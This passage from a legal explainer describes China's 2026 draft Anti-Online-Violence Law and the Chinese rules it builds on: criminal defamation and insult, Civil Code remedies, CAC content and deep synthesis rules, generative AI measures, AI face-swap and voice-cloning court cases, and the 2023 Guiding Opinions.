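# China's July 2026 draft law on online violence and the Chinese rules it builds on

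## What online violence means in Chinese law, and the general rules in place by 2022

On 29 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft Anti-Online-Violence Law (反网络暴力法) and asked for public comments by 28 August. The draft has seven chapters and 60 articles, according to *反网络暴力法公开征求意见* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Cao's *Draft law unveiled to combat cyberbullying* (2026) notes that it will be China's first law devoted to online abuse if lawmakers adopt it. Much of its content comes from older rules. Courts could already punish insult and defamation, victims could already demand that platforms take posts down, and the CAC had been issuing rules on abusive content for years. Readers need this background to tell the draft's new duties from existing ones that it moves into a stronger form of law. The oldest of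 these rules are the general laws in place by 2022, most of which lawmakers wrote without online mobs in mind.

### The term

The Chinese term for online violence, 网络暴力, combines the words for "network" and "violence", but it does not require physical violence. It refers to insults, rumours, threats, harassment and the exposure of private details when they come in quantity, either from a crowd attacking one target at once or from a single person who will not stop. The draft law was released with the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice inviting comments, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知* (2026). It defines online violence as "concentrated or sustained" infringement of the reputation, privacy and similar rights of a person or organisation, which excludes a single rude comment on its own.

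In 2022 no Chinese statute defined online violence. CAC rules on public accounts, the channels that bloggers and media outlets run on social platforms, forbade account holders to harm reputations through "online violence" but did not define the term. Liu Yanhong, a professor of criminal law at the China University of Political Science and Law, sorted scholars' definitions into three groups in *网络暴力治理的法治化转型及立法体系建构* (Liu 2023), an article on legislating against online violence. The narrowest definition covers only direct attacks on a victim, chiefly insult and defamation. A broader one adds harassment of the kind Chinese lawyers call "soft violence". The broadest also counts acts that the victim never notices, such as abuse in a group chat to which the victim does not belong. Liu preferred the broadest, arguing that an attack happens whether or not its target sees it, and that a legal concept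 must be able to expand as technology changes. That definition also takes in a great deal of ordinary quarrelling, and the draft law's requirement of concentration or persistence limits that reach.

English translations of 网络暴力 differ because no English term fits it well. Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026) and Cao's report for China Daily use "cyberbullying", while the law firm CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026) and the trade association USITO (2026) use "cyberviolence". An earlier China Daily (2023) editorial on draft CAC rules used both "cyberviolence" and "online violence". "Cyberbullying" is the most natural English, but it suggests schoolchildren and is an odd word for an attack on a company, which the draft covers. Chinese also has a separate word for cyberbullying, 网络欺凌, which Liu treats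 as one type of online violence and discusses mainly in connection with minors. "Online violence" is the literal translation and has some international precedent. The Chinese text of the UN Human Rights Council's *暴力侵害妇女及其原因和后果问题特别报告员关于从人权角度审视对妇女和女童的网络暴力的报告* (2018), a report on abuse of women and girls, uses 网络暴力 where the English has "online violence".

### Ranks of law and the price of breaking them

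The word "law" in the draft's title also matters because the rank of a Chinese legislative text determines which punishments it may create. Statutes (法律) rank highest. The Legislation Law, *中华人民共和国立法法* (2015), reserved the basic statutes on crime, civil matters and state organs for the full session of the National People's Congress and left other statutes to its Standing Committee, which meets between the yearly sessions. Local people's congresses also pass regulations, but the lower ranks relevant here come from the central government and its ministries. The Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, lists the penalties each rank may create. Shantou Municipal Government's *《行政处罚法》新旧条文对照表* compares the old and new wording, and the current rules are as follows.

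| Rank | Who makes it | Administrative penalties it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any kind; only a statute may create penalties that restrict personal liberty, such as detention (Article 10) |
| State Council regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government | Any kind except those that restrict liberty, and only within the statute's limits where a statute already penalises the act (Article 11) |
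| Departmental rules (部门规章) | Ministries and regulators such as the CAC | Where no statute or State Council regulation exists: a warning, public criticism or a capped fine (Article 13) |
| Policy notice and similar documents (规范性文件) | Government bodies at any level | None (Article 16) |

Article 13 leaves the cap to the State Council, which set it at 100,000 yuan in a notice on applying the law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021). The limit rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation concerns citizens' life and health or financial security and has done harm, and a ministry that wants more must get the State Council's approval. A fine set by a ministry also may not exceed the fine that a statute or State Council regulation imposes for a similar violation. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见* (2024), a guidance document on fines, requires ministries to keep applying the 2021 notice.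 It also restates that if a statute already penalises an act without providing for a fine, departmental rules may not add one.

CMS reports that the draft's top fine for a company is 10 million yuan. That is a hundred times the ordinary limit on fines under departmental rules and fifty times the higher limit, which a regulator could perhaps argue applies to abuse that drives people to self-harm.

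The ceiling is less restrictive than these numbers suggest, because departmental rules can refer to a fine that a statute has already created. For example, Article 68 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law set a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for a network operator that failed to stop banned information, remove it and keep records, if the operator refused to correct the failure or the case was serious. The authorities could also suspend its business or revoke its licence. The CAC could use that fine to enforce its own content rules, but only for failures that Article 68 describes. Article 68 does not obviously cover a duty to warn a user that a pile-on is forming or to provide a button for saving evidence. CAC rules also cannot define a crime or change how courts handle a case, because the Legislation Law leaves those matters to statutes. Under the State Council's 2021 notice, a ministry is to ask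 for a statute or a State Council regulation if it has used rules to impose a fine for some time, still needs the fine, and the matter calls for higher law.

### Insult and defamation as crimes

In 2022, the strongest legal recourse for a victim of online violence was Article 246 of the Criminal Law. In serious cases, it punishes publicly insulting someone or inventing facts to defame them with up to three years in prison. In less serious cases, the police could act under Article 42 of the law on public security penalties. According to Liu, even a fairly serious case under that article brought at most 10 days' detention and a fine of 500 yuan, which was too light to deter anyone.

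In September 2013, the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecution office, defined "serious" online defamation in a judicial interpretation, a document that tells courts how to apply a statute. Defamation is serious once internet users have viewed the same false item 5,000 times or reposted it 500 times. Whatever the count, it is also serious if the victim or a close relative suffers a mental breakdown, self-harms or commits suicide, or if the offender has received an administrative penalty for defamation within the past two years.

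Those figures are low for a large platform. Liu mentions a woman who published cartoons mocking a murder victim, Jiang Ge, and Jiang's mother. Users reposted the material from just one of the woman's accounts more than 1,500 times and viewed it more than ten million times, though her offence was insult, for which the interpretation sets no such count. The thresholds work poorly for a crowd. A victim of online violence typically faces many strangers who each wrote a single line, and a court cannot add their posts together, although it may add up one person's defamatory posts over a year.

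Even when a case reaches the threshold, the state does not normally prosecute insult or defamation. The victim must bring a private prosecution (自诉), name the accused and prove the offence. This is difficult online, where the accused may be known only by a username, posts can disappear, and the platform holds the view counts and registration data. A 2015 amendment to Article 246 eased the burden slightly by allowing the court to ask the police for help when a victim of online insult or defamation had real difficulty producing evidence, but the victim still had to go to court first. Public prosecutors could take over only if the offence seriously endangered social order or the interests of the state. The 2013 interpretation gave examples such as mass incidents, public disorder, and ethnic or religious conflict, so severe harm to a private person did not clearly qualify.

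A case from Hangzhou shows how much that exception mattered. In July 2020 a shopkeeper named Lang filmed a woman collecting a parcel. Lang and a friend named He then invented a chat in which she appeared to seduce a courier, and Lang shared the video and the fake messages in a group on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Other people spread the story far beyond the group, and the woman lost her job. The police detained the two men for nine days. To seek a criminal conviction, she had to start a private prosecution, which she did that October. By December the case was national news. That month local prosecutors recommended that the police open a criminal investigation, and the case became a public prosecution. In April 2021 the court gave both men one-year sentences, suspended for two years.

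The Supreme People's Procuratorate later made the case a model for other prosecutors, as guiding case 137. Liu welcomed the change from private to public prosecution because it unsettled people who rely on the old maxim that the law does not punish a crowd (法不责众). The change was justified on the grounds that targeting an ordinary stranger makes everyone less safe online, which extended the public-order exception well beyond riots and ethnic conflict. It is hard to say whether the outcome would have been the same for a victim whom the newspapers ignored. Even in this case, only the two men who made up the story stood trial, not the people who spread it across the country.

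### What the Civil Code offered

Victims face lower requirements in civil cases than in criminal ones. The text of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, appears to give them broad protection. It has an entire book on personality rights, which cover a person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and similar interests.

The fastest remedy is the personality-rights injunction in Article 997. An applicant needs evidence that someone is infringing these rights or is about to, and that the harm will be hard to repair unless it is stopped promptly. The court can then order the person to stop before the applicant has won a lawsuit. Judges seem to have used this power sparingly. Xinmin Weekly's *网暴之恶*, a July 2023 magazine report on online violence, called injunctions rare in such cases. It observed that an application took so long that a direct complaint to the platform would often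 serve the victim better, and that an injunction was useful mainly when the platform disputed that the content was unlawful. Zhu Wei, a communications law specialist whom the magazine interviewed, praised Article 997 but said courts would not grant the injunctions victims asked for, though this was his impression and not backed by figures. An order against named individuals is also poorly suited to abuse by a crowd.

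Article 1019 is the provision closest to AI-generated abuse. It forbids anyone to violate another person's right in their likeness by defacing it or by forging it with information technology. A face-swapped video therefore breaks the Code even if it damages nobody's reputation, and the victim need not prove that viewers believed it. The article protects only the likeness, so the fake chat messages in the Hangzhou case would have counted as an attack on reputation under other articles. The ban applies to the forger, whom the victim must find, and the article does not require makers of forging tools to mark what the tools produce.

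Articles 1194 to 1197 bring in the platform. They work in this order:

- Under Article 1194, users and network service providers are liable for their own infringements online.
- Under Article 1195, a victim may send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. The provider must forward it to the user concerned and take necessary measures, such as deleting or blocking the post or disabling the link. A provider that delays shares liability for the additional harm.
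- Under Article 1196, the user may reply with a statement and evidence that no infringement took place. The provider passes this to the victim, and lifts the measures if the victim does not complain to the authorities or sue within a reasonable time.
- Under Article 1197, a provider that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the user.

This procedure depends on the provider responding, and because it handles one post at a time, it does very little against attackers who post in bulk. Zheng Linghua, a young woman who was targeted after posting a photograph of herself with pink hair at her grandfather's hospital bed, asked her abusers to delete their comments. They ignored her, and her complaint to the platform failed, Xinmin Weekly (2023) reported. She died in 2023. When the wife of an internet celebrity complained about recordings that used her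 likeness without permission, the platform removed them, but new accounts then posted new ones. Zhou Zhaocheng, a lawyer who had gathered evidence in another abuse case, told the magazine that some attackers used technical means to produce posts in bulk and attract traffic they could sell, and that many accounts sometimes shared one IP address.

### The CAC's content rules of 2020

Platforms also had duties that did not depend on a victim's complaint. The main source was a set of departmental rules on the "ecology" of online content (网络信息内容生态治理规定), in force since 1 March 2020 and reprinted in Lanzhou University's handbook of internet regulations, *网络安全法规摘编手册*. None of the 42 articles uses the term online violence, but several cover conduct it involves. Article 6 lists illegal content, including material that insults or defames others or infringes their reputation or privacy. Article 7 lists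 "undesirable" content, such as gossip about scandals and incitement to discriminate against groups or regions. Platforms may not carry illegal content and must guard against undesirable content. Article 10 requires them to act at once when they find either, keep records and report to the authorities. Article 21 forbids users, content producers and platforms to insult, defame or threaten people online, spread rumours or invade privacy. Article 24 bans fake accounts and the manipulation of user accounts, which organised attackers use to make a few people look like many.

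Article 23 bars anyone from using "deep learning, virtual reality and other new technologies" for activities that statutes and State Council regulations prohibit. Deep learning is the technique behind deepfakes, so the CAC evidently had synthetic media in mind by 2020. But the article covers only acts that were already illegal, such as defaming someone with a generated video. It doesn't require a label on the video or a record of who made it, and it places no specific duty on the company that supplied the software.

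The penalty clauses reflect the limits of the rules' legal rank. Articles 34 to 40 set no fines. Platforms are to warn offending producers, restrict their functions or close their accounts. The CAC may summon a negligent platform for a talk, warn it, set a deadline for correction and, if it refuses or the case is serious, order it to stop updating content. For heavier penalties, the rules refer to "relevant laws and administrative regulations", which for a platform that carried illegal content meant above all the Cybersecurity Law, with its maximum fine of 500,000 yuan. A user who broke Article 21 by insulting someone could still face a police fine of up to 500 yuan or prosecution under Article 246 of the Criminal Law.

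### Liu Yanhong's case for one statute

In a 2023 article, Liu argued that these separate weaknesses together justified new legislation. The existing provisions were scattered across the Civil Code, the Criminal Law, the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and many departmental rules and judicial interpretations, and each covered online violence only when it involved some related wrong. Privacy rules, for example, applied if attackers had exposed private information, but not if they had only stalked or bullied someone online. Officials handling a real incident had to divide it into insult, rumour and doxing (publishing someone's personal details) and judge each part separately, which in Liu's view obscured the scale of the whole. The law also dealt poorly with psychological harm, since traditional criminal doctrine makes it difficult to treat a suicide as the consequence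 of words.

People who joined an online attack without starting it tended to escape liability altogether. Liu cites a dispute that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in August 2023. A man had sent a popular blogger abusive private messages. The blogger posted the messages with the man's photograph and account details, and followers insulted him. Only the blogger was held liable for the attack. Liu also argues that because several agencies are in charge of enforcement, officials compete for cases during a national campaign and pass them to one another once it ends.

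Liu proposed an Anti-Online-Violence Law, the same name as the 2026 draft. It would follow the model of the December 2021 law against organised crime and the September 2022 law against telecom and online fraud, each of which gathers the civil, administrative and criminal rules on one problem. The new law would define online violence and grade it by type and severity, clearly make the CAC the lead agency, and oblige platforms to act at every stage from early warning to helping victims. A chapter on liability would refer serious cases to the existing criminal provisions. Liu wanted criminal liability to cover active participants as well as ringleaders, with lighter, non-criminal measures for people only marginally involved. A State Council regulation would add the details, and the top court would expressly extend the Article 997 injunction to online violence.

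The fines needed a statute because of the ceilings on departmental rules, and so did any change to court procedure. Other complaints concern the habits of judges and police. If judges are reluctant to grant an injunction that the Civil Code already provides, or the police punish only the ringleaders, a new statute can push them to change but cannot guarantee that they will. Liu also conceded that scattered rules have their uses, since lawmakers can fit each one to its setting and amend it easily. The article pays little attention to free speech and mostly weighs security against the growth of the digital economy. Xinmin Weekly found people who worried about free speech and asked whether tougher punishment would deter the public from legitimate criticism.

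In January 2024, Liu was still among the legal scholars calling for a dedicated law, in China Daily's *Experts call for specialized law to be enacted to target online harassment* (2024). When the draft appeared in July 2026, Cao quoted her among the experts who praised it.

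## The deep synthesis and generative AI rules of 2022 and 2023

The 2020 content rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) banned illegal uses of deep learning but gave no specific duties to the companies that supplied the software. Two later sets of departmental rules added such duties. The CAC issued the Provisions on deep synthesis with the industry and police ministries in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. It issued the Interim Measures on generative AI services with six other agencies, and these took effect on 15 August 2023. Both sets of rules cover AI-generated abuse of private people, though this was only one of the drafters' many concerns.

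Deep synthesis (深度合成) is the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It is much broader than "deepfake" because Article 23 of the Provisions lists chatbots, music generation and 3D reconstruction alongside face swapping and voice conversion. The Cyberspace Administration of China was already warning in December 2019, when it answered questions about new rules on online audio and video, that deepfakes could threaten political security, social stability and individual rights. In its explanatory note to a January 2022 draft of the Provisions, the agency said lawbreakers were using deep synthesis to damage people's reputations and to impersonate them for fraud. Creemers (2022), in *Translation*, published the note in Chinese with an English version of the draft.

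### Who must do what under the deep synthesis Provisions

| Role | Who it is | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | An organisation or individual that offers a deep synthesis service | Check users' identity, review inputs and outputs, label content, keep logs, handle complaints, refute rumours |
| Technical supporter | An organisation or individual that gives a provider technical support | Secure training data, review algorithms, assess face and voice tools, file algorithms |
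| User | An organisation or individual that uses the service to make, copy, publish or spread information | Make no illegal content or fake news, leave labels in place |
| App store | A platform that distributes deep synthesis apps | Check an app's security assessment and filing, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules |

If a small company runs a face-swapping app on another firm's technology, the small company is the provider and the other firm is the technical supporter. An individual can also be a provider, whereas the January 2022 draft counted only organisations.

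Before a user can publish through the service, the provider must verify the user's real identity (Article 9). It can use a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the national online identity service. The provider should therefore still be able to identify someone who abuses a stranger under a false username.

Under Article 14, a company that offers a tool for editing faces or voices must prompt the user to inform the person whose face or voice will be altered and to obtain that person's separate consent. The article does not require the company to check that the user did so. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules, advises companies to build a separate consent pop-up into the process, but a harasser can click through it without obtaining consent.

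Article 10 also requires the provider to review users' inputs and the service's outputs, by software or by hand, and to keep a database of features for recognising illegal and undesirable content. When the provider finds such content, it must deal with it, keep records, report to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

All output must carry a mark that does not interfere with its use, and the provider must keep logs as other laws require (Article 16). Output that could mislead the public, such as imitated voices, swapped or generated faces, text that imitates a human writer and realistic virtual scenes, must also carry a conspicuous label (Article 17). Nobody may remove or hide these marks. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies set out the details in the Labelling Measures of 2025.

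The draft that Creemers translated required the marks and logs to let the provider identify and trace its own content after publication. The final text still requires the marks and logs but no longer states this purpose. It also drops a duty to stop transmitting unlabelled content until someone labels it.

A provider that discovers false information made with its service must promptly refute it, keep records and report to the CAC (Article 11). But a face-swapping app may have no way to reach the people who saw a fake video on another platform, and the article does not explain how the app should refute the video for them.

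Two further duties apply before any abuse happens. Providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", roughly the ability to sway or organise the public, must file their algorithms with the authorities under separate rules on recommendation algorithms, and so must technical supporters. The English text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits the reference to those separate rules. The same providers need a security assessment when they launch a new product or function. Any tool that generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information also needs one, so a face-swapping template must be assessed even if nobody could use it to sway public opinion.

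### What the generative AI Measures add

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that supplies its model through an API, an interface that other software can call, also counts as a provider. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a bank's internal writing tool is not covered. News, film and artistic uses follow any special rules the state has made for them. If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC must have other bodies take technical measures against it, which presumably means blocking it.

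Article 4 lists the harms of online violence more directly than the deep synthesis Provisions do. People who provide or use generative AI may not endanger others' physical or mental health, or infringe their rights to likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information. The January 2022 draft of the Provisions had a similar list, but the final Article 6 mentions only the "lawful rights and interests of others".

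Under Article 9, a provider carries the responsibility of a producer of online content. The company behind an image generator therefore cannot easily argue that the person who typed the prompt was the only author of the result. Article 14 then sets out what it must do when something goes wrong:

- If the provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities.
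- If it finds a user breaking the law with the service, it must warn the user, limit the functions available, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the matter.

The duty to correct the model matters for online abuse because deleting one image does not stop the tool from making a similar one a minute later. However, the Measures set no deadline for the correction and no test of whether it worked. A provider could meet the duty by blocking a few words in prompts or by retraining the model extensively, and the authorities have little basis in the text for choosing between the two.

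Services that could sway or mobilise the public must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter local registration for products that call an already filed model. These products must show users which model they rely on and its filing or registration number, so a victim who knows which app made an image can at least identify the model behind it.

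### Rules triggered by a technology and rules triggered by a harm

Both texts impose duties on companies that offer certain technologies. A face-swapped video needs a label whether it is pornography or a birthday greeting. The Criminal Law's article on insult and the CAC's later rules on online violence instead apply based on harm. Under the insult article, it makes no difference whether the offender typed the insult, drew it or generated it with AI.

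Because both sets of rules start with the technology, the regulator can act before there is a victim. Identity checks and security assessments apply from the outset, and they reach toolmakers who never deal with the person depicted. But neither set of rules has a separate category for abuse. An abusive deepfake counts as illegal content, and the provider handles it through the same procedure as fraud, pornography or incitement to overthrow the government. Zou and Zhang, academics in law and communication, describe the Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content in public-facing services. That aim includes protecting individuals, although the procedure does not start with them.

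Online violence also depends on quantity, which these rules do not take into account. If 500 people each generate one mocking picture of the same woman, the harm to her comes from the total, but the provider has to judge each picture separately, and some may be lawful on their own. The rules do not cover people who type their insults by hand, and they probably do not cover someone who runs a downloadable model on a home computer, since nobody is providing that person with a service. The platform that carries the resulting content still has duties under the 2020 content rules.

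A rule that depends on the technology used also requires someone to determine how content was made, which can be difficult. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight AI cases, includes a dispute over a short post of advice about work and learning to drive. A platform's detection software classified the post as unlabelled AI content, so the platform hid it and barred its author, Tang, from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI. The court accepted that platforms may check for AI content, but it ordered this one to restore the post and delete the violation from its records because the platform could not explain its finding.

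### What a victim could demand

If someone uses an app to turn a colleague's photograph into a sexual image and posts it in a group chat, the colleague can complain to the app's provider. Both sets of rules require the provider to have a complaints channel open to the public. The provider must handle the complaint and report the result within a time limit it sets and publishes. If it finds the image illegal, it must act against the content and the user.

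That may prevent further images, but copies of the first are already on a chat platform, usually run by another company. The colleague has to use the Civil Code's notice procedure to get those removed. The colleague can also report the app to the authorities, although Article 18 of the Measures gives that right expressly only to users of the service. Neither text gives the colleague a right to compensation or an apology, or a way to learn the abuser's name. Article 11 of the Measures forbids providers to share users' inputs and usage records illegally, so a provider has good reason to refuse a private request for them.

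The penalties are also limited, and neither text sets a fine of its own. Article 22 of the deep synthesis Provisions leaves the punishment of providers and technical supporters to other laws and administrative regulations, with heavier punishment for serious consequences. If the authorities find a large security risk, they can require the service to stop registering users or updating content until the provider has dealt with it. The generative AI Measures also defer to other laws first. If those have no penalty for the violation, the authorities may warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem, then suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. Users are subject to the ordinary police penalties and the Criminal Law.

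The CAC's draft in Creemers would have fined providers 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct certain violations, where no higher law already set a penalty. The final rules omitted the fine. The ordinary limit on fines in departmental rules does not alone explain the omission, because that limit was 100,000 yuan. The final rules also omitted a sentence that made anyone who caused harm by breaking the rules civilly liable, but this probably changed little, since the Civil Code applies anyway.

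Authorities can fine AI app companies under the statutes behind these rules. Jin's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), a news report on the amended Cybersecurity Law, describes a Beijing company whose app let users upload AI avatars. The app collected data on which other apps people had installed and required storage access it did not need. The authorities found that this excessive data collection violated the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. They issued a warning and a fine and ordered the company to correct the problem. The case did not involve abuse of anyone's image.

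In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Those totals cover AI misuse in general and don't measure how many victims of abuse got help.

### Cloned voices and swapped faces in court

People who wanted a remedy for themselves sued, relying mainly on personality rights and personal information protection. In the cases below, the Beijing Internet Court did not base its published reasoning on either the deep synthesis Provisions or the generative AI Measures.

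In the case closest to online violence, Cheng and Sun were in the same WeChat photography group. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photograph into an anime-style picture in revealing clothes and posted it to the group, where it set off crude discussion. Cheng repeatedly asked Sun to stop, but Sun sent Cheng more pictures privately, some with an exposed chest and a deformed body, including one with three arms. The court held that the group post violated Cheng's rights in likeness and reputation, and that the private pictures violated Cheng's dignity even though nobody else saw them. It ordered a public apology and compensation for emotional harm, and neither side appealed.

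An AI label would have done little for Cheng, because nobody would have mistaken these pictures for photographs. A working review of inputs and outputs might have stopped them, but Cheng sued only Sun, and the court did not consider what the software's provider should have done. The court's comment on the case repeats some of Article 4 of the generative AI Measures almost word for word, including the duty not to endanger others' physical and mental health. Judges can evidently use the Measures to describe how a user should behave, even when the remedy comes from the Civil Code.

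The court's first ruling on a face-swapping app, in June 2024, was less favourable to the claimants on likeness. Two women known for videos in historical Chinese dress found that an app was selling their videos as templates in which paying users could replace the women's faces. China Daily's *Face swapping app fined for infringements* reported that the operator had to pay 3,500 yuan, stop the infringement and apologise. The payment was compensation, despite the word "fined" in the headline. In the judgment on one of the women, Liao, the Beijing Internet Court found no violation of likeness, because the app had replaced her face and the remaining clothes, make-up and lighting did not identify her. It held the operator liable for processing the facial information in her video without consent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the operator was liable even though another company supplied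 the face-swapping service.

A person whose face a user pastes into a pornographic video is still recognisable and can rely on the right to likeness, but the performer whose face was replaced needs a different legal argument. CMS's case note *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer* (2026) describes a separate case in Shanghai's Jiading District, in which the claimant was the photographer who owned the copyright in 13 videos that a face-swapping applet had used. China Justice Observer's *SPC’s 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court included the ruling among its typical intellectual property cases for 2024.

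A case about a cloned voice reached the Beijing Internet Court slightly earlier. China Daily's *AI generated voice mimicry infringes on rights* reported that Yin, a voice artist, discovered her voice in audiobooks she had never recorded. She had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them and passed them to a software company. The software company used a single recording to build a text-to-speech product, which it sold and which eventually reached another company's platform. In April 2024 the court held that a speaker's rights cover a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can recognise the speaker from its tone, intonation and pronunciation. Copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone the voice.

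Yin sued five companies. The media company and the software company had to compensate her, and the software company and the platform operator had to apologise. The platform operator and the two other companies in the sales chain owed no damages because they were not at fault. The Supreme People's Court named the judgment a typical case in May 2025. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) loosely compares this to marking it as a precedent. Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non infringement of personality rights by AI voice* reports a later decision that an AI voice did not infringe personality rights.

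A provider can be liable if it helps to create harmful content. A celebrity surnamed He sued the company behind a bookkeeping app in which users could create AI companions. Many users had made companions with He's name and photographs. The company's software recommended the character to other people and supplied it with flirtatious lines and picture stickers that users had uploaded. The Beijing Internet Court found that the company had encouraged and organised the creation of the character, so it could not claim to be a neutral supplier of technology. It had to apologise publicly and pay compensation. The ruling leaves less clear whether the provider of a general-purpose image generator that only follows users' prompts would be liable.

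### What still applies in 2026

Both sets of rules remain in force. Han Kun's April 2026 overview lists them as current and mentions no amendment to either, and in November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was still publishing filings made under the generative AI Measures. However, the Measures refer by name to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, and an amended version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026, so the punishment for breaking the Measures can change without any change to their wording. The older State Council regulation on internet information services, one of the legal bases for the deep synthesis Provisions, is also under revision, and the CAC opened a second round of public comment on it in July 2026.

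The CAC has continued to write rules for particular technologies. Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, and in April it published draft rules on digital humans. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) describes these as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour. According to Han Kun, the draft would require a digital human to be cancelled once the real person concerned withdraws consent. The 2022 Provisions give no such right to someone whose face or voice a user has altered.

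## The online violence rules of 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, the Chinese authorities wrote rules that apply because of what people do to a victim, whatever tools they use, unlike the deep synthesis and generative AI rules, which apply because of the technology a company offers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first sent a notice to platforms in November 2022. In September 2023, the top court, the top prosecution office and the police ministry issued the Guiding Opinions, which cover crimes and court procedure. The CAC then issued departmental rules that took effect in August 2024. None of these documents is a statute, so none could create a new crime.

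### The November 2022 notice

In January 2022 Liu Xuezhou, a teenager who had searched for his birth parents, killed himself after strangers attacked him online. On 2 November that year the CAC adopted a notice telling platforms to do more against such attacks, and it issued the notice on 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Notice on Effectively Strengthening the Governance of Cyber Violence*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

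Platforms were to detect attacks early, protect the person under attack and penalise the accounts responsible. Xinmin Weekly described a "one-click" protection function for users facing a flood of abuse. Platforms could bar an abusive account from posting and, depending on the circumstances, close it, stop its owner from registering another or refer the matter to the police.

A policy notice cannot create administrative penalties, so these were sanctions that platforms could impose on their own users. Zhou Zhaocheng, a lawyer in the Liu Xuezhou case, told the magazine that the measures were far from adequate, and that real-name registration and the display of users' locations only helped to find where abuse came from. Zhou wanted every user to have a points balance that abusive posts would reduce, so that abusers could not start over under a new username.

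### From the June 2023 draft to the September text

Zheng Linghua, whom strangers had attacked over her pink hair, died in early 2023. In late May a car killed a six-year-old boy inside his school in Wuhan, and internet users mocked his mother for dressing brightly. She killed herself on 2 June. The South China Morning Post's *Cyberbullying* reported that on 9 June the court, the prosecution office and the police ministry published draft guidelines on punishing online violence. That day a Wuhan news outlet asked users of the social network Weibo whether they supported heavier punishment, and about 3,700 of the 4,000 who answered said yes.

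The three bodies had probably started drafting before the Wuhan case. In April the top prosecution office had already told prosecutors to punish online violence severely. The public had until 25 June to comment on the draft. This was a short period, but according to Caixin Global's *Decisive Action Is Needed to Beat Cyberbullying* (2023), China had never before opened a normative document on criminal matters to public comment.

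The final text, *关于依法惩治网络暴力违法犯罪的指导意见* (2023), is dated 20 September. The three bodies released it at a press conference on 25 September, together with a set of model cases. Its 20 articles set out how police, prosecutors and judges should use existing law. In the official transcript, *“两高一部”相关部门负责人就依法惩治网络暴力指导意见答记者问* (2023), Zhou Jiahai, a deputy director of the top court's research office, explained that this guidance was needed because Chinese law has no single offence of online violence. The authorities therefore have to match each act to whichever offence fits it.

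| Act | Offence under the Criminal Law |
|---|---|
| Making or spreading rumours online that damage someone's reputation, in serious cases | Defamation (Article 246) |
| Publicly insulting someone online through wanton abuse, malicious disparagement or the exposure of private matters, in serious cases | Insult (Article 246) |
| Organising a "human flesh search", in which people illegally gather someone's personal details and publish them to an unlimited audience, in serious cases | Infringing citizens' personal information (Article 253-1) |
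| Using public accounts to push illegal online violence content in order to attract attention and traffic | Illegal use of information networks (Article 287-1) |
| As a network service provider, failing to deal with such content and then defying a regulator's order to correct the failure, so that it spreads widely or other serious circumstances arise | Refusing to perform network security duties (Article 286-1) |

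Acts too minor to be crimes can still bring a police penalty. If one act fits several offences, the court applies the one with the heaviest punishment. Zhou Jiahai gave the example of a person who invents a rumour and, when the victim protests, demands money to keep it from getting worse. That person may have committed both defamation and extortion.

The provision on service providers changed between the draft and the final text. According to Xinmin Weekly, a provider would have committed the offence under the draft if it neglected its duties in order to exploit a hot topic or attract traffic. The final article omits this motive, so prosecutors do not have to prove it. They must still show that the company refused to obey a regulator's order, and a platform that is merely slow to act will normally comply once it receives one.

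### When the state prosecutes

The Criminal Law generally leaves insult and defamation to private prosecution, in which victims bring and prove their own cases. Zhou Jiahai explained that this is traditionally because people who insult each other usually know each other and often have a history, so the victim may prefer privacy or reconciliation to a public trial. Online, the attackers are often strangers whom the victim may be unable to identify, and their numbers make the harm far greater.

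The Criminal Law already allowed public prosecution where an insult or defamation "seriously endangers social order". Article 12 of the Guiding Opinions describes four situations that meet this condition:

- The victim or a close relative suffers a mental breakdown, commits suicide or comes to similar harm.
- The offender picks an ordinary member of the public as a target, the material spreads widely and it sets off a mass of vulgar or malicious comments that seriously disrupts order online.
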